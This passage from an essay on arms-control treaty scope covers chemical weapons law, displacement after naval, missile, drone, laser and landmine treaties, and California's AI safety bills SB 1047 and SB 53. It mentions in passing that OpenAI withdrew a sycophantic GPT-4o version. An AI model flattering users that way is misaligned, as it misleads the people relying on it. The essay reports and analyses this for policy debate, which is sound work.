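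The argument about gas shells is weak because it implies that the declaration banned nothing. Every weapon is meant to make the enemy harmless, so on this reading no shell could have had spreading gas as its sole object. The claim of retaliation is also weak. France had used an irritant in August 1914, but it was not lethal, and modern historians reject the idea that Germany was responding to it. Vec points out that a country claiming a right of reprisal also concedes that the rule was valid, since otherwise there would have been no violation to answer.

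The ban on poison was the best argument against Germany. Even if the 1907 treaty did not formally apply, it recorded a much older custom that applied regardless of who had signed. But before the war, lawyers had mostly associated the ban with poisoned wells, food and weapons. Frantz Despagnet, a professor in Bordeaux, was unusual in comparing poisoned air to poisoned water in 1905.

The narrow declaration may even have weakened the broad rule. Antoine Pillet, a French law professor at the Sorbonne with no obvious reason to help Germany, argued in 1918 that Article 23(a) covered only solid and liquid poisons, because governments had dealt with gas elsewhere. A note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* argues more convincingly that the declaration applied the older bans to one particular weapon. It would be odd if a promise not to fire gas had made it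 lawful to release the same gas from a cylinder. But Pillet's argument shows the danger of adding a specific rule to a general one without stating that the general one still applies.

### Would wider wording have stopped the attack?

Historians give little reason to think that broader wording would have stopped Germany from using gas. Isabel Hull, whose work Vec discusses at length, argues that military institutions dominated the decision and that German leaders treated international law as an obstacle or a tool. A 1902 handbook from the German general staff had already taught officers that a state could use any means that helped achieve the aim of a war, subject to custom but not to law. On this account, Germany would have treated a ban on "any release of gas" the same way it treated the ban on poison.

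Vec's own explanation is less specific to Germany. He notes that officers in other countries also resisted legal limits on weapons, and that some lawyers outside Germany accepted that extreme necessity could override the laws of war. In the article on History News Network, the historian Marion Dorsey argues that Germany did not technically breach the ban on projectiles but did break its spirit. This view fits the 1899 text, though it leaves open whether Germany broke the ban on poison.

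The Allies soon used gas too. When the Red Cross appealed to both sides in February 1918 to stop, the Allies defended their use as a reprisal. By the end of the war, armies had used twenty chemical agents and caused 1.3 million casualties, including more than 90,000 deaths, according to DIIS's *One hundred years of chemical weapons*. Most of this happened after both sides had stopped treating the law as a serious restraint, so it would be wrong to blame the deaths on the word "projectiles".

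Later events also suggest that broad wording is not enough. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined a treaty that clearly covered it. In July 1944 Winston Churchill wanted to use chemical weapons against Germany. His chiefs of staff argued against this on military grounds, not on the text of a treaty. Ulf Schmidt's *Preparing for Poison Warfare* suggests that they may have exaggerated Britain's capability while arguing that the time was wrong.

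### From gas shells to any toxic chemical

Italy broke the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans bacteriological warfare and the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and any liquid, material or device that works in a similar way. The protocol drops the words "projectiles" and "sole object", so it covers chlorine whether it is released from a shell or a cylinder.

The Protocol was still narrow in other ways. It banned use but not production or storage, and many countries joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind. The phrase "other gases" also led to a long disagreement about tear gas. The United States used tear gas in Vietnam, arguing that the Protocol did not cover it.

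The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 dealt with all these problems. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, in the words of NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*. They can therefore no longer defend the use of chemical weapons as a reprisal. The convention also prohibits riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare.

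The definition of a chemical weapon rests on the general purpose criterion, which covers every toxic chemical unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, for example, as a solvent in inks, but it is also an ingredient for mustard gas. To decide whether a stock of it is a chemical weapon, an inspector would need to ask three questions.

1. Is it a toxic chemical or a precursor, meaning an ingredient for one? A toxic chemical is one that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals" through its action on life processes. Mustard gas clearly qualifies, so thiodiglycol is covered as a precursor.
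2. What is it for? The convention permits peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Making ink is allowed and making mustard gas for an army is not.
3. Do the type and quantity fit that purpose? Suppose a factory needs five tonnes a year for its ink and has 300 tonnes in a warehouse. It has enough for 60 years, so ink is not a believable explanation for most of the stock.

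Identical drums of thiodiglycol can therefore be a lawful industrial supply in one building and a chemical weapon in another. This almost reverses the 1899 rule, under which a government could defend a gas shell by pointing to any second purpose. Now it needs a permitted purpose and a quantity to match. Intentions are hard to prove, which is a weakness, but the third question helps because inspectors can weigh a stockpile and compare it with a factory's output.

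### What the lists are for

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Inspectors use these to decide where to concentrate, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, explains that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

Schedule 1 is for the most dangerous chemicals. OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2018) lists the criteria for adding one, including past use as a weapon and a structure closely related to that of a chemical already on the list. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, which covers chemicals with small-scale peaceful uses. Producers must declare it, and nobody may export it to a country outside the convention, according to WordDisk's *List of Schedule 2 substances (CWC)*. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities,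 such as phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War.

Chlorine is on none of the lists, because too many water plants and factories need it for routine declarations to be practical. It is still a chemical weapon if someone releases it to hurt people. Novichok nerve agents were also unlisted when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The attack was illegal even though the agent was unlisted, and governments added these agents to Schedule 1 the following year.

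A gap in the lists is a much smaller problem than a gap in the definition, because using an unlisted chemical as a weapon is still unlawful. It still matters, though, since inspectors are less likely to find a programme based on chemicals that nobody has to declare.

The table applies the four sets of rules to the same acts.

| Act | 1899 Declaration | 1907 ban on poison | 1925 Protocol | 1993 Convention |
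|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing chlorine from cylinders in war | Not covered by the wording | Banned, if gas counts as poison | Banned | Banned |
| Firing shells that spread gas and fragments | Disputed | Banned, if gas counts as poison | Banned | Banned |
| Using tear gas as a method of warfare | Disputed | Doubtful | Disputed | Banned |
| Storing gas shells in peacetime | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
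| Police use of an anaesthetic aerosol | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed; most voting states rejected it in 2021 |

### Permitted purposes and the police

A definition this broad needs exemptions, because without them the convention would prohibit anaesthetics, pesticides and much of the chemical industry. One exemption is for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", but the word "including" made its scope unclear. Police can already spray tear gas and similar irritants by hand or from a drone. "Including" suggests that law enforcement is wider than riot control, so police might be allowed to use other chemicals too.

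The most controversial candidates were incapacitating agents, especially drugs that act on the central nervous system. An irritant makes people's eyes and throats burn, and the effect normally fades soon after they leave the area. A drug such as fentanyl can make people unconscious and stop their breathing.

Governments were interested in these agents before the exemption existed. During the Cold War, the United States stockpiled one called BZ, which causes confusion and hallucinations. The exemption gave governments a lawful reason to keep working on agents that the convention would otherwise have prohibited.

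### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002, over 40 armed Chechen separatists took more than 900 people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre. They had placed explosives in the building and 18 suicide bombers among the audience, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011). Three days later, Russian forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system, stormed the theatre and shot most of the bombers while they were unconscious.

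More than 730 hostages got out alive. Counts of the dead differ slightly because Russian authorities used different methods. Investigators had counted 129 by the end of 2002, including a few people who were shot, and later sources usually give 130. *Analysis of clothing and urine from Moscow theatre siege casualties* (2012) attributes 125 deaths to the aerosol combined with inadequate medical care. If there were 979 hostages, as *Fentanyl and its derivatives* reports, those deaths were about one in eight of them.

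The rescue was badly prepared. Planners had asked hospitals to get ready for bullet and explosion wounds, and medical staff did not know which drug they were dealing with. Survivors and relatives said that rescuers left unconscious people on their backs and that some of them choked. The Russian government maintained that the care was adequate and that staff injected naloxone, an opioid antidote.

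Four days after the raid, Russia's health minister confirmed that the gas contained derivatives of fentanyl but did not name them. The 2012 study found two such drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, on the clothing of British survivors, and a probable trace of carfentanil in another survivor's urine.

*The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* reports that Russia argued the convention did not cover the drugs because they were not lethal. That argument was poor even apart from the deaths, because the definition of a toxic chemical covers chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation. Law enforcement was a much better defence, since the raid took place inside Russia, against criminals who were threatening to kill hundreds of people.

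The European Court accepted that Russia could use the gas but found that Russia had planned the rescue so poorly that it violated the hostages' right to life. Odynova's *Strasbourg Awards Dubrovka Hostages $1.6M* (2011) puts the compensation at about €1.25 million. The court applied human rights law, so its judgment did not settle what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

Supporters of the exemption can fairly point out that a conventional assault might have set off the explosives and killed far more people. But it is very hard to give a crowd a safe dose of these drugs through the air. The drug has to work quickly enough to stop a bomber from reacting, and its concentration varies across a room. Releasing barely enough to subdue a gunman in a far corner may kill someone sitting under a vent, and a child or a sick person may tolerate much less. The OPCW's scientific advisers concluded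 that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols.

### The 2021 decision

Diplomats took years to agree on what they were discussing. CBW Events (2019) recounts that in 2014 Australia suggested replacing "incapacitants" with "central nervous system-acting chemicals" because the older word was limiting the debate. "Incapacitant" describes the result the user hopes for, but the chemical used in Moscow often killed people. The new term describes how a chemical works in the body.

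On 1 December 2021 the parties adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*. It classes the aerosolised use of these chemicals as "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Australia, Switzerland and the United States had led the effort, and 52 countries sponsored the text. The vote was 85 to 10, according to a US compliance report posted on Iran Watch.

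The convention's rules require a two-thirds majority of the countries present and voting, and the decision passed easily. But the 85 countries that voted for it were fewer than half of the 193 members, and some countries abstained from votes at the conference because they wanted decisions made by consensus. If the convention had required consensus, as the UN talks on autonomous weapons do, Russia could have blocked the decision alone.

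Countries disagree about whether the decision is binding. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) presents it as forbidding this use in law enforcement. According to Quinn's summary of the conference, *OPCW* (2021), South Korea thought the decision recorded a common understanding but created no obligations. South Korea's reading is closer to the wording, since the decision did not amend the convention. Even so, a government that repeated the Moscow operation would find it much harder to claim that the exemption protected it.

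Russia's envoy objected that the decision contradicted the convention and did not specify which chemicals it meant. He put the number at about 10,000, many of them used in farming and medicine, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The number is less of a problem than it sounds because the decision applies to spraying these chemicals at people for law enforcement. It doesn't affect a hospital that injects fentanyl or a farmer who uses a pesticide.

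The United States had also long suspected that some countries were using the exemption to hide offensive military research, according to its statement in LatestLY, and its compliance report names Russia and Iran. These accusations come from a rival, and there is little public evidence for them. But the exemption makes them hard to check, because a police laboratory and an army laboratory could study the same aerosol in much the same way.

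The decision helps with this by confirming that devices specifically designed to harm people with such aerosols are chemical weapons. It does not directly address research that doesn't involve a device, or other ways of giving people the drugs. Governments also asked the OPCW's scientific advisers to keep reviewing the subject and report to the convention's review conferences. The first review conference after the decision, in May 2023, ended without an agreed final document.

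With a broad definition, governments argued about the exemptions instead, where much less was at stake. The 1899 wording left out a weapon that armies could use against whole divisions. The 2021 dispute was about one way police could use one class of drugs, and governments could narrow the exemption by a vote without reopening the treaty.

Exemptions can still cause problems after governments have agreed on the wording. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from a Ukrainian trench near the front line. The OPCW did not say who had used the gas. Ukraine accuses Russia, which denies using chemical weapons. The convention plainly bans tear gas as a method of warfare, but police in almost every country are allowed to keep it, so a stock of tear gas grenades does not show that a government plans to use them in war.

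## What happened to technologies just outside other arms treaties?

The clearest case of displacement is the race to build large cruisers after a 1922 treaty capped battleships. Nuclear warheads and armed drones also multiplied after agreements that left them out or controlled them loosely, but both would probably have spread anyway. Bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines were also narrowly worded but worked fairly well for decades.

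Three questions help to show whether a rule pushed governments towards something it left out:

1. Did the excluded technology spread after the rule?
2. Did the rule give anyone a reason to turn to it?
3. Would it have spread anyway?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty, so the best evidence on the third question is usually what governments were already planning and what countries outside the treaty did. The gas attack at Ypres, for example, is a poor example of displacement because Germany would probably have used gas even if the ban had been worded more broadly.

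### Cruisers after the Washington Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their battleships and battlecruisers. It set a total tonnage of these ships for each navy and capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 16 inches. Apart from aircraft carriers, navies could build any number of other warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches.

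The five navies went on to build 59 heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns, most of them close to 10,000 tons. The United States built 18, Britain and Australia had 15 between them, Japan built 12, and France and Italy built seven each.

After the treaty, navies normally built cruisers at the maximum size it allowed. They could no longer compete freely in battleships, and a 7,000-ton cruiser would be at a disadvantage against a rival's ship built to the limit.

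Navies would have built some large cruisers even without the treaty. Britain already had a few of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, which is largely why negotiators set the limit where they did. American planners also wanted big ships that could cross the Pacific. But most cruisers under construction before the treaty were smaller than 8,000 tons and had guns of 6 inches or less. The treaty probably changed the size of cruisers more than their number.

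Two later ships are even better evidence, because their designs are hard to explain without a treaty. The 1922 treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it was larger than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier *Ryujo* at about 8,000 tons. In 1930, a new treaty limited the number of cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan responded with the *Mogami*, a large cruiser with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and later replaced those guns with ten 8-inch guns.

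Even so, the 1922 treaty reduced naval building overall. The United States cancelled six battleships of 43,200 tons each, about 259,000 tons in total. Its 18 heavy cruisers totalled roughly 180,000 tons and were much weaker, since their 8-inch shells weighed about an eighth as much as 16-inch ones. A substitute can therefore do less harm than the weapon it replaces, even when countries build it quickly.

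### Did the Treaty of Versailles cause German rocketry?

A popular account holds that Germany developed military rockets because of an oversight in the Treaty of Versailles. The 1919 treaty severely restricted German heavy artillery and banned military aircraft, but did not mention rockets. Around 1930 the German army began funding rocket research, and in 1932 it hired Wernher von Braun. His team later built the V-2, which could carry a one-tonne warhead about 320 kilometres.

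The account is plausible as far as motive goes. An army forbidden to have long-range guns or bombers has a reason to look for another way to hit distant targets. Walter Dornberger, the officer who ran the programme, also pointed out that the treaty did not mention rockets.

Some historians doubt that the Treaty of Versailles's omission of rockets mattered much. Michael Neufeld, who wrote a standard history of the German rocket programme, gives more weight to the ambitions of artillery officers, who remembered the enormous gun that had shelled Paris in 1918. The army was also secretly violating the treaty during the 1920s by training pilots and tank crews and testing poison gas in the Soviet Union. It probably would have tested rockets even if the treaty had banned them.

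Later events also count against the popular account. Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits in 1935, so Germany could build all the bombers and heavy guns it wanted. If the army had valued rockets only as a legal substitute, its interest should have faded. Instead, it opened a large rocket centre at Peenemünde in 1937 and spent far more than before. The treaty may have helped the research to start, but it does not explain why Germany went on to build the V-2.

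### More warheads on each missile

In May 1972, at the end of their first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers, such as underground silos and submarine tubes. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

The United States and the Soviet Union were both moving to multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. By the late 1970s the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. That comes to roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers, so the number of launchers was no longer a good measure of how much destruction either side could cause.

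But the United States had first tested these missiles in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, two years before the agreement. It wanted to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and to cover more targets cheaply. On the day they signed the interim agreement, the two countries also signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences, which removed much of the need to overwhelm them. The United States continued its programme anyway. This suggests that the warheads would have multiplied even without a limit on launchers.

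The agreement may have had more effect on the Soviet Union, which first tested such missiles in 1973. The Soviets could no longer increase their forces by digging more silos, so extra warheads became more attractive. However, Soviet leaders also wanted to match the Americans, and would have had enough reason to add warheads from that alone.

The negotiators knew about the problem, and in 1970 each side proposed a ban that the other would not accept. The American version required inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviet version allowed further tests, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. Henry Kissinger, who led American policy on the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. The 1991 START treaty finally limited warheads as well as launchers, allowing each side at most 6,000 warheads.

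### Drones below the 500-kilogram line

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement, founded in 1987, under which 35 governments restrict exports of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes the regime's two categories. Category I covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members should nearly always refuse to export these. A drone that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load is in Category II, where governments have more discretion over exports.

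The regime's 500-kilogram threshold suits a rule about nuclear weapons, because a simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly that much. A drone can destroy a tank with a far smaller payload. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, and more than 30 countries have ordered it. Iran's Shahed-136 can fly more than 1,000 kilometres with a warhead of around 50 kilograms. Ten Shaheds can together deliver about 500 kilograms of explosive, but the regime assesses each drone separately.

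Armed drones have spread. According to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020), 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, compared with three before 2011. According to SIPRI (2026), one-way attack drones increasingly resemble short-range missiles, and no binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones.

It is less clear that the 500-kilogram payload limit made anyone build smaller drones. China has said that the models it exports fall just below Category I, according to the longer version of the 2020 essay, published in Majalla as *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. The Wing Loong 2, a Chinese drone that looks like the American MQ-9 Reaper, carries 480 kilograms, which seems suspiciously close to the limit, but Shephard Media's *China takes wraps off Wing Loong 2* attributes the low figure to the engines available to China. Another Chinese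 drone, the CH-5, can carry 1,200 kilograms, according to CSIS, an American think tank. Even a stated payload of 480 kilograms might not keep a drone out of Category I, because members are supposed to consider whether it could carry more by taking less fuel.

There is better evidence that the regime led buyers to turn to China, which is not a member, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. Of the 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, 11 bought them from China, while the United States exported them only to France. AIN's *Chinese UAV Spreads Its Wings* (2017) reported that Chinese models had done well where the regime prevented other exports. *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), a statistical study, found that non-democracies became significantly more likely to acquire armed drones after 2010, and attributed this to China's entry into the market.

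The regime therefore probably had more effect on who sold armed drones, and to some extent who got them, than on whether they spread. Cheap cameras, engines and satellite navigation would have made small drones attractive to armies however the rules were worded. A lower weight limit would not have bound Iran, which is also outside the regime. The regime did better at its original task. Horowitz (2017) credits it with slowing the spread of long-range ballistic missiles and, to a lesser extent, cruise missiles.

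### How American policy changed

Foreign competition became the main argument for relaxing the American rules. In 2017, the United States began asking other members to loosen the drone guidelines. In July 2020, without their agreement, it decided to treat some Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres an hour. Kimball notes in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* that American weapons manufacturers had lobbied for years for easier exports.

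Later administrations loosened the rules further. In January 2025 President Biden eased the policy on Category I systems for certain partners with strong export controls (Arms Control Association, *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls*, 2025). That September the State Department announced that it would review drone exports in much the same way as exports of crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia. An American official said the aim was to stop giving up the market to Turkey and China.

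The changes in 2026 mainly concerned less sensitive drones. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, let companies send commercial drones that fly for less than an hour to most members of another export control group without a licence. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that a broader rule in August lets many drones that fly for less than three hours and less than 300 kilometres go to most countries without a licence. The rule keeps stricter controls on drones with a longer range, and even stricter controls on those that can carry 500 kilograms that far. It also keeps controls on short-range drones with certain thermal cameras or lasers, since a buyer could remove the equipment and use it elsewhere.

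In a strategy published in August, the White House (2026) suggested that further reforms to how the United States applies the regime might help close allies contribute more to shared defence.

Sales by countries outside the regime gave the United States a reason to weaken its controls on the large drones that the regime was supposed to cover, a consequence that the three questions do not address.

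### Lasers that dazzle and shells that burn

Two agreements set their limits by what a technology is designed to do. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not ban dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight.

Dazzlers did spread. American soldiers, for example, used them at checkpoints in Iraq to warn drivers who did not stop. The ban on blinding lasers gave manufacturers a reason to aim for a temporary effect, but the army mainly wanted something to use before opening fire, and would probably have bought dazzlers without the ban.

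A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so a dazzler that is safe at 300 metres may injure an eye at ten. FAS, an American scientists' organisation, warns that looking directly into even a low-power laser can destroy the part of the retina used to see fine detail. The protocol requires armies to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness, including training. An army could break this rule by using a lawful dazzler without regard to distance.

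Blinding lasers have not become a common weapon, although in 1995 China was marketing a portable laser that could damage eyesight from two or three kilometres away, and the United States was developing lasers that could have blinded people. That January, an American delegate argued that a ban would interfere too much with legitimate military lasers, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Nine months later, governments agreed on a ban that still allowed lasers against optical equipment. The ban may have succeeded partly because blinding lasers were not very useful, since smoke or goggles can block them and a rifle is cheaper. But two large armies were interested enough to pay for development, so the ban probably made some difference.

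The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons has been less successful. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. White phosphorus catches fire in air and can burn through flesh to the bone, but armies also use it to make smoke and light. The protocol excludes smoke and illumination munitions that burn things incidentally.

The most notorious uses of white phosphorus were in Fallujah in 2004 and Gaza in 2008 and 2009. In Fallujah, American troops fired it at insurgents to drive them out of cover, then attacked with high explosives. In Gaza, Israel burst phosphorus shells over populated areas, and some of the burning material hit a United Nations compound.

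However, these cases are poor evidence that the wording led armies to use phosphorus. The United States did not join the incendiary protocol until 2009, and Israel has never joined, so neither was bound by it at the time. Armies had already used white phosphorus in both world wars. The exclusion gives governments a useful legal defence, but there is little sign that it led armies to use phosphorus more often.

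The protocol's strictest rule prohibits attacking military targets among civilians with incendiary weapons dropped from aircraft, but its rule for artillery and other weapons fired from the ground is weaker. An army that fires phosphorus shells can therefore rely on both the exclusion for smoke and the weaker rule for artillery.

The laser protocol is also harder to evade partly because of a small difference in wording. It covers a weapon if blinding is "one of" its combat functions, while the incendiary protocol covers a weapon only if burning is its primary purpose. Suppose a company designs a shell both to make smoke and to burn soldiers out of trenches. Under the incendiary protocol, the company can argue that the shell's main purpose is to make smoke. With the laser protocol's wording, the burning function would be enough to cover the shell.

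### A narrow ban on landmines

The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines bans mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them. It does not ban anti-vehicle mines or devices that a soldier sets off remotely.

This design wording works better than the incendiary protocol's because inspectors can test whether a mine meets it. A mine that explodes under ten kilograms of pressure will go off under a child's foot, whatever its maker says about its purpose. A typical anti-vehicle mine needs more than 100 kilograms. Inspectors can't tell from a smoke shell whether an army plans to use it to make smoke or to burn people.

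Countries that joined the ban on anti-personnel mines destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Both the ban and clearance programmes contributed to this fall, but casualties have since risen. Armies kept their anti-vehicle mines, which were already common, and there is little evidence that the ban made them more common.

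The landmine ban may have encouraged a safer substitute. The United States never joined, but it came under pressure to give up mines that explode without a human decision. It developed Spider, a system in which sensors alert a soldier, who decides whether to fire. If an army replaces a weapon that can kill farmers for decades with one that somebody has to operate, the ban has achieved much of what its supporters wanted.

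SIPRI reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all recently left the convention, citing the threat to their security from Russia's war in Ukraine. They wanted the option of using the banned mines themselves, which has little to do with what the convention leaves out. Broader wording would not have kept them in, and might have given them another reason to leave.

### Comparing the cases

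The table gives the most likely answers. Most answers in the fourth column are judgements about what governments would have done without the rule, so they are less certain than the others.

| Excluded or loosely controlled technology | Did it spread afterwards? | Did the rule give a reason? | Would it have spread anyway? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cruisers, after 1922 | Yes | Yes, strongly | Partly, but many ships would have been smaller | Clear displacement, though less naval building overall |
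| German military rockets, after 1919 | Yes | Possibly | Probably | Weak case |
| Extra warheads on missiles, after 1972 | Yes | Somewhat, mainly for the Soviet Union | Yes, mostly | At most a small effect |
| Smaller armed drones, after 1987 | Yes | Little for size; more for buying from China | Yes, mostly | Some change of seller |
| Dazzlers, after 1995 | Yes | Somewhat | Probably | Small effect, towards a less harmful device |
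| White phosphorus munitions, after 1980 | No clear increase | Little | Already common | Useful legal defence, but little sign of displacement |
| Anti-vehicle and command-fired mines, after 1997 | No clear increase in anti-vehicle mines; some new command-fired systems | Somewhat, for command-fired systems | Already common | Little harmful displacement |

Only the cruisers are a strong case of displacement, but one case in seven is not a reliable estimate of how often narrow agreements displace activity. People write more about treaties that seem to have gone wrong, so a list of well-known examples will include too many failures. Suppose that 100 agreements leave a close substitute free and that ten of them lead to displacement. If writers discuss all ten but only five of the other 90, two-thirds of the cases they discuss will be failures, even though the true rate is one in ten.

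Estimates of how often displacement happens could also be too low, because minor cases may go unnoticed. A fair estimate would need a complete list of arms agreements from a given period, drawn up before anyone looked at what happened after them.

One case that rarely comes up in this debate is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones. In almost 60 years, no country has built a large arsenal of conventional weapons there. That may change, since the United States set out plans in 2025 for a missile defence system with interceptors in space. If it does, the main reason will probably be progress in missiles and rockets rather than the treaty's wording.

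## Why do rule-makers choose narrow scopes, and do the reasons hold?

One very good reason for a narrow scope is that people can usually learn from a small harm and fix its cause, but a large enough catastrophe may leave no second chance. The other reasons hold only in part. A shortage of testers justifies dealing with the worst harms first, but not ignoring the rest. California's experience suggests that lighter duties help a bill pass, but it is weaker evidence that a shorter list of harms does. Other laws cover many of the excluded harms, but the main examples don't require anyone to test a model before release. Some writers raise a more fundamental objection, that many small harms could add up to a catastrophe.

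### Few testers, and mistakes that nobody can undo

Some tests need people who are hard to find. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, but its safety advisers can also ask for "deep dives", such as studies in a biology laboratory. When California considered making developers hire outside auditors, commenters warned that the profession was immature and had no agreed standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators first delayed the audit requirement until 2030 so that the profession could grow, then dropped it.

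If testers are scarce, it makes sense to start with the harms that do the most damage on average. A risk with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing ten million people would kill an average of 10,000 people a year. That is 20 times as many as a risk that reliably kills 500 people a year, even though in most years the larger risk would kill no one.

That is an argument about where to start. A developer's tenth biology test probably adds less than its first fraud test, so at some point the developer should move on to other harms. Testers also have different expertise. The clinicians who helped OpenAI test for emotional reliance could not have written its virology questions, so dropping their work would have done little for biology testing.

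A stronger argument is that catastrophic harms cannot be corrected afterward, so checks before release matter most for them. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days and then added the missing test, but no company could undo a pandemic or compensate the families of a million victims. This argument is sound as long as smaller harms stay small and correctable.

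### Can anyone check a broad duty?

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* listed three kinds of critical harm and added a fourth, "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Two careful developers could read that clause and test for quite different things, and an inspector would struggle to say which was wrong. This ambiguity mattered a great deal because the bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

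But a narrow definition can also be hard to check. Before release, a developer has to judge whether a disaster that causes 50 deaths is a "foreseeable and material" risk. Experts can disagree widely about that, even though the deaths would be easy to count afterward. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the definition in a 2025 draft of SB 53 vague, even though the definition no longer had the open clause.

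Some duties to prevent small-scale harms are also easy to check. An inspector could find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot offers a crisis line to a user who mentions suicide. How easy a duty is to check depends on how well people understand the harm and can test for it, and only loosely on how many people the harm could kill.

Industry groups made a related argument when they asked for a tighter definition. They quoted experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed after the veto, and who advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning the danger that AI models add to that of earlier technology such as search engines. But some kinds of fraud and persuasion would also count as marginal risks, not just catastrophes, because a search engine can't hold thousands of friendly conversations at once to win people's trust.

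### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Supporters of narrow scope often point to California, where SB 1047 failed in 2024 and the more modest SB 53 became law a year later. The two bills differed in many ways.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Financial threshold | $500 million | $1 billion |
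| Can separate attacks count together? | Yes, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Only if they form a single incident |
| Cyberattacks directed by humans | Yes, if the model gave precise instructions | Mostly excluded |
| Duties before release | Assess the model and take reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a framework and a summary of risk assessments |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
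| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 was therefore already limited to very large harms, though it could cover more attacks that build up or that people direct. Legislators also weakened the bill before it reached the governor. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* reports that, at Anthropic's request, they barred the Attorney General from suing over careless safety practices until critical harm was imminent or had happened.

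In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their size and cost, arguing that this could create a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted the rules to consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He did not complain that the bill covered too many harms, and if anything his argument supports covering more kinds. He then signed SB 53, which still selects models by computing power.

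The bills differed most in the duties they imposed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the controversial provisions that the later bill dropped, including the power to shut a model down completely, requirements before training, yearly audits and the heavy penalties. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, argues in *SB 53* that the bill's drafters made considerable concessions to industry to improve its chances of becoming law.

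Some of those concessions did narrow the harms. The July 2025 draft covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected that existing software could assist in one, and the final law mostly leaves out attacks that people direct. The groups also asked lawmakers to exclude blackmail and theft by deception, but the law still covers extortion and theft by false pretences.

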